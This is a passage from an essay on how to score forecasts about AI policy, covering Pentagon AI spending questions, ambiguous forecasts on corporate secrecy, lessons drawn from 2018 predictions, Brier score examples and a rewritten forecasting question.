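The crowd's forecast was probably right. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2020) finally resolved in April 2021 in the range from $400 million to $500 million, which contains the crowd's mean. The forecast likely looked like a miss because contract reports can arrive up to 90 days late, as the organisers noted in a follow-up, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2021).

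The crowd had put 22% on the range containing the early figure and 35% on the range containing the final one, so the score for the same forecast depended on when someone looked up the answer. Its Brier score would have been 0.85 on the early figure, worse than the 0.80 for equal odds, but was 0.59 on the final figure.

The crowd's mean forecast for Pentagon AI grants was $94.6 million, more than double the actual figure of $41.3 million, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021). After the correction, only this question is evidence that the crowd may have overestimated military interest in AI.

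The organisers never scored the follow-up on contracts because they lost access to the data. Other questions also lack scores, and RAND Forecasting Initiative preserves them for only 298 of its 409 published questions. The platform moved from CSET to the University of Maryland and then to RAND before closing. Policy questions often take years to resolve, so scoring them requires continued funding for data and staff.

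### Why secrecy is hard to score

Forecasts about secrecy can be hard to grade because the evidence needed may itself be secret. For example, in early 2020 a press report described a new OpenAI project to train a system on images, text and other data using massive computing resources. OpenAI had not let interns attend the meeting that announced the project.

That April, forecasters began answering Metaculus' *When will OpenAI unveil their secret AI project?* (2020). The median answer from 90 people was 11 June 2021, and the middle half of the crowd's probability fell between late March and mid-September of that year. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous in May 2022.

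OpenAI had released several systems by then, including GPT-3, which worked only with text, and programs that connected text with images. Outsiders could not tell whether one of these was the project or part of it, or whether OpenAI had abandoned the project or was still hiding it.

Forecasting sites leave ambiguous questions out of their accuracy scores. This biases the record on secrecy, because the questions that get a score will mostly be about secrets that came out. A forecaster who correctly predicted that a secret would be well kept would usually get no credit for it.

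Openness can also be hard to grade. Beck, Aldred and Morrison (2023) wrote a question about open-source frontier AI with a separate answer for 1 January of each year. The site resolved it as no for 2024 and yes for 2025, then annulled 2026. By other measures, open models were still months behind the best closed ones at the start of 2025, so the yes must depend on how the question defined the frontier. Counting papers avoids the need to define the frontier, but a count can rise for reasons unrelated to openness, as the ratio of papers to job postings showed.

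### Lessons tested against the cases

Forecasters were usually better at predicting the direction of change than its date. State of AI Report says this of its own failed predictions, and its list supports the claim, since at least four of them came true late. The United States brought Asian chip companies into its dispute with China, someone spent over $1 billion training a model, Anthropic became a leading laboratory, and SoftBank bought Graphcore, one of five chip start-ups the report had named as possible takeover targets. But direction is easier to predict than date, and forecasters can still get it wrong, as Hogarth did on antitrust.

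The forecasts were less accurate about causes, at least when companies were involved. Ten of the 14 claims named a cause and were at least partly right about the event. Of those ten, four were right or mostly right about the cause, three were partly right and three were mostly wrong. The four that were right or mostly right were all about governments or armies. The three that were mostly wrong were about why research would become secret and who would pay for AI. Each explained companies' decisions by motives that belonged to states or by fear of attackers.

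Misidentifying the cause of an event leads to wrong predictions about what happens next. Someone who attributed OpenAI's secrecy in 2023 to security would have expected Chinese laboratories, which worked under a more controlling government, to be even more secretive. If they had attributed it to profit instead, they would have been less surprised when those laboratories gave their model weights away to win customers.

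Controls tended to last where governments could enforce them. The controls on chips and chipmaking machines survived in some form, but the 2018 search for AI software to control produced one narrow rule, and no one ever had to comply with the control on model weights. Flynn had already named the conditions for enforcement in 2020, which were a few suppliers and machines too large and delicate to smuggle, so this explanation does not rest only on hindsight.

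The 2026 cryptography case complicates this lesson. Research is hard to police, yet the NSA reportedly tried to limit it, perhaps because only two or three companies could do the work. How few parties a government has to control may matter more than whether the thing being controlled is physical. The lesson is also a better guide to which controls survive than to which ones governments will try.

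Forecasters who relied on nuclear history went wrong mainly about money and ownership. The US government paid for the atomic bomb and so could classify the results, and Hogarth used the Manhattan Project as his model for state spending on AI. But companies own most of the important work in AI. The forecasters' mistake was to reason from the period after the government had taken over nuclear research. The earlier voluntary censorship of 1940 did resemble the consultations of 2026.

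Strategists still use the nuclear comparison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases its proposals on deterrence and nonproliferation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws instead on internet governance, consumer products and energy, and on rules such as building codes and seat belt requirements, though it warns that no two cases are entirely parallel. These examples are a better guide than nuclear weapons are to how a government regulates companies that already exist. They are little help with secrecy, since rules like seat belt requirements didn't force companies to consult intelligence agencies.

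Governments also reverse their own rules, as Washington did with chips in 2025. The European Commission made a milder change when it phased in the AI Act's duties and relied first on a voluntary code, so State of AI gave itself partial credit for predicting a softer start to the law. But American controls on chipmaking equipment have stayed in place since 2022, while the government relaxed rules on chips that earned it revenue. Forecasters should therefore leave some probability for reversal, and more where a rule costs powerful people money.

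### Objections to the record

These lessons come from very few cases, and the cases overlap. Hogarth wrote or co-wrote nine of the 14 claims. To see how many would be enough, suppose a forecaster gives events a 60% chance and they actually happen 70% of the time. The error is visible only once it is larger than the noise, which is roughly two standard errors:

2 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n) = 0.1, so n = 84

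It would take about 84 independent forecasts to detect that a forecaster's estimates were ten points too low, and even the State of AI record has fewer. So the lessons are best treated as guesses to test on new questions.

Hindsight also affects which forecasts people remember. Readers returned to Hogarth's essay because governments did start protecting their AI companies, while other confident essays from 2018 may have failed unnoticed. A list of forecasts avoids this problem if it is published before the outcomes and kept complete. State of AI's 48% is therefore a more realistic guide to how a confident one-year forecast will fare than the reputation of any single essay.

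Some forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. OpenAI could make the forecast in its own charter come true, and Hogarth joined the British government's AI effort in 2023. The US government largely did what Flynn recommended, so nobody found out whether general software controls would have backfired as he expected. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends conditional forecasts, which give the chance of a disaster with and without a policy. These help people choose a policy, and they keep a warning that helped prevent a disaster from looking like a mistake. But they are harder to score, because only one of the two conditions ever happens.

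The last objection is that a strict deadline is unfair to people who see something coming early. State of AI Report rejects this: "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." One compromise is to ask for a new probability each year. For example, suppose three forecasters each repeated the same probability every year until the prediction about Asian chip companies came true in its third year.

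| Probability given each year | Year 1: no | Year 2: no | Year 3: yes | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.30 |

The forecaster who said 30% was early but still scores better than the sceptic. The forecaster who was sure from the start scores worst, though a pass-or-fail review in year three would have rated that forecast highest. If the event had not happened by the end of year three, the sceptic would easily have had the best score.

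### Newer research on forecasting AI policy

Recent studies have tried to compensate for the shortage of cases. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) assembled 1,260 dated AI policies and 711 expert analyses to test how well language models predict what happens to a policy and whom it affects. It kept official outcomes separate from judgements that a model had extracted from experts' writing. This separation matters because a forecaster who agrees with the experts may repeat their mistakes.

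The study compared two approaches. In one, several copies of a model played companies, officials and other interested groups and argued with each other. In the other, a single model saw all the information together. The single model forecast better than the role-playing copies, as did models trained specifically on policy cases. The study warned that convincing dialogue is a weak substitute for accuracy. A similar warning could apply to the 2018 essays, which told persuasive stories about what states and laboratories wanted.

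*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in several rounds, to study European AI policy. The experts rated the probability and desirability of each outcome separately. Most expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade, though they thought this very undesirable. They strongly wanted robust global institutions by 2030 but thought them much less likely.

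Asking both questions makes wishful thinking easier to spot. It would have helped with Hogarth's essay, where readers have to work out whether he expected Britain to buy back DeepMind or only wanted it to. However, the survey's answers are ratings from 1 to 5, such as "fairly likely", and a Brier score requires numerical probabilities.

AI may also make forecasts easier to produce. In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* described AI systems as about as good as the best human forecasters on some subjects, including geopolitics. If so, AI could produce thousands of forecasts on AI policy instead of a few dozen, as long as the questions have clear answers.

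### Rewriting one forecast from 2018

The prediction that a major research institution would go dark over geopolitical concerns has four undefined terms: "major", "goes dark", "key work" and "geopolitical". It also combines an event with a cause. A clearer version would start from this question:

*By 29 June 2019, will OpenAI, Google, Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu, or a company one of them owns, publicly confirm that it is withholding a completed AI research result, and still be withholding it six months later?*

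The question counts only confirmed withholding because nobody can count cases that never become known. The six-month period excludes ordinary publishing delays. Forecasters would then give separate probabilities for what is withheld, why, and how.

| Part | Question | Answer for 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Did the company withhold a method? | No known case |
| Weights | Did it withhold the weights of a model it had described? | Yes: OpenAI, with GPT-2 |
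| Cause | If it withheld either, did its announcement give national security or rivalry between states as a reason? | No |
| Instrument | If it withheld either, was the means a law, an official request or the company's own choice? | Company's own choice |

Suppose a forecaster in June 2018 had given 10% to a withheld method, 30% to withheld weights, and 20% to a security reason if either happened. The Brier scores would be 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04. The forecaster underestimated the chance that weights would be withheld but was right to doubt that security would be the reason. A single grade of "hit" or "miss" would not have shown both results.

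The question also needs rules for the grader, who should not be the author. The rules should list which documents count as evidence and set the date for checking them, to avoid what happened with the Pentagon contracts. A second check ten years later could account for secrets revealed since the first, with both results kept on record.

The same wording, with a later deadline, would have worked reasonably well in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on 5 December that they were withholding their cryptographic methods, so the six months would end in June 2027. The answer about the cause would depend on whether the evidence could include the NSA's remarks about foreign spies or only the companies' own statement. The list of instruments would need another option for a company that chose to withhold its methods after consulting officials. A careful writer could have included that option in 2018,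 because the cryptographers' voluntary arrangement with the NSA in 1980 had worked in much the same way.
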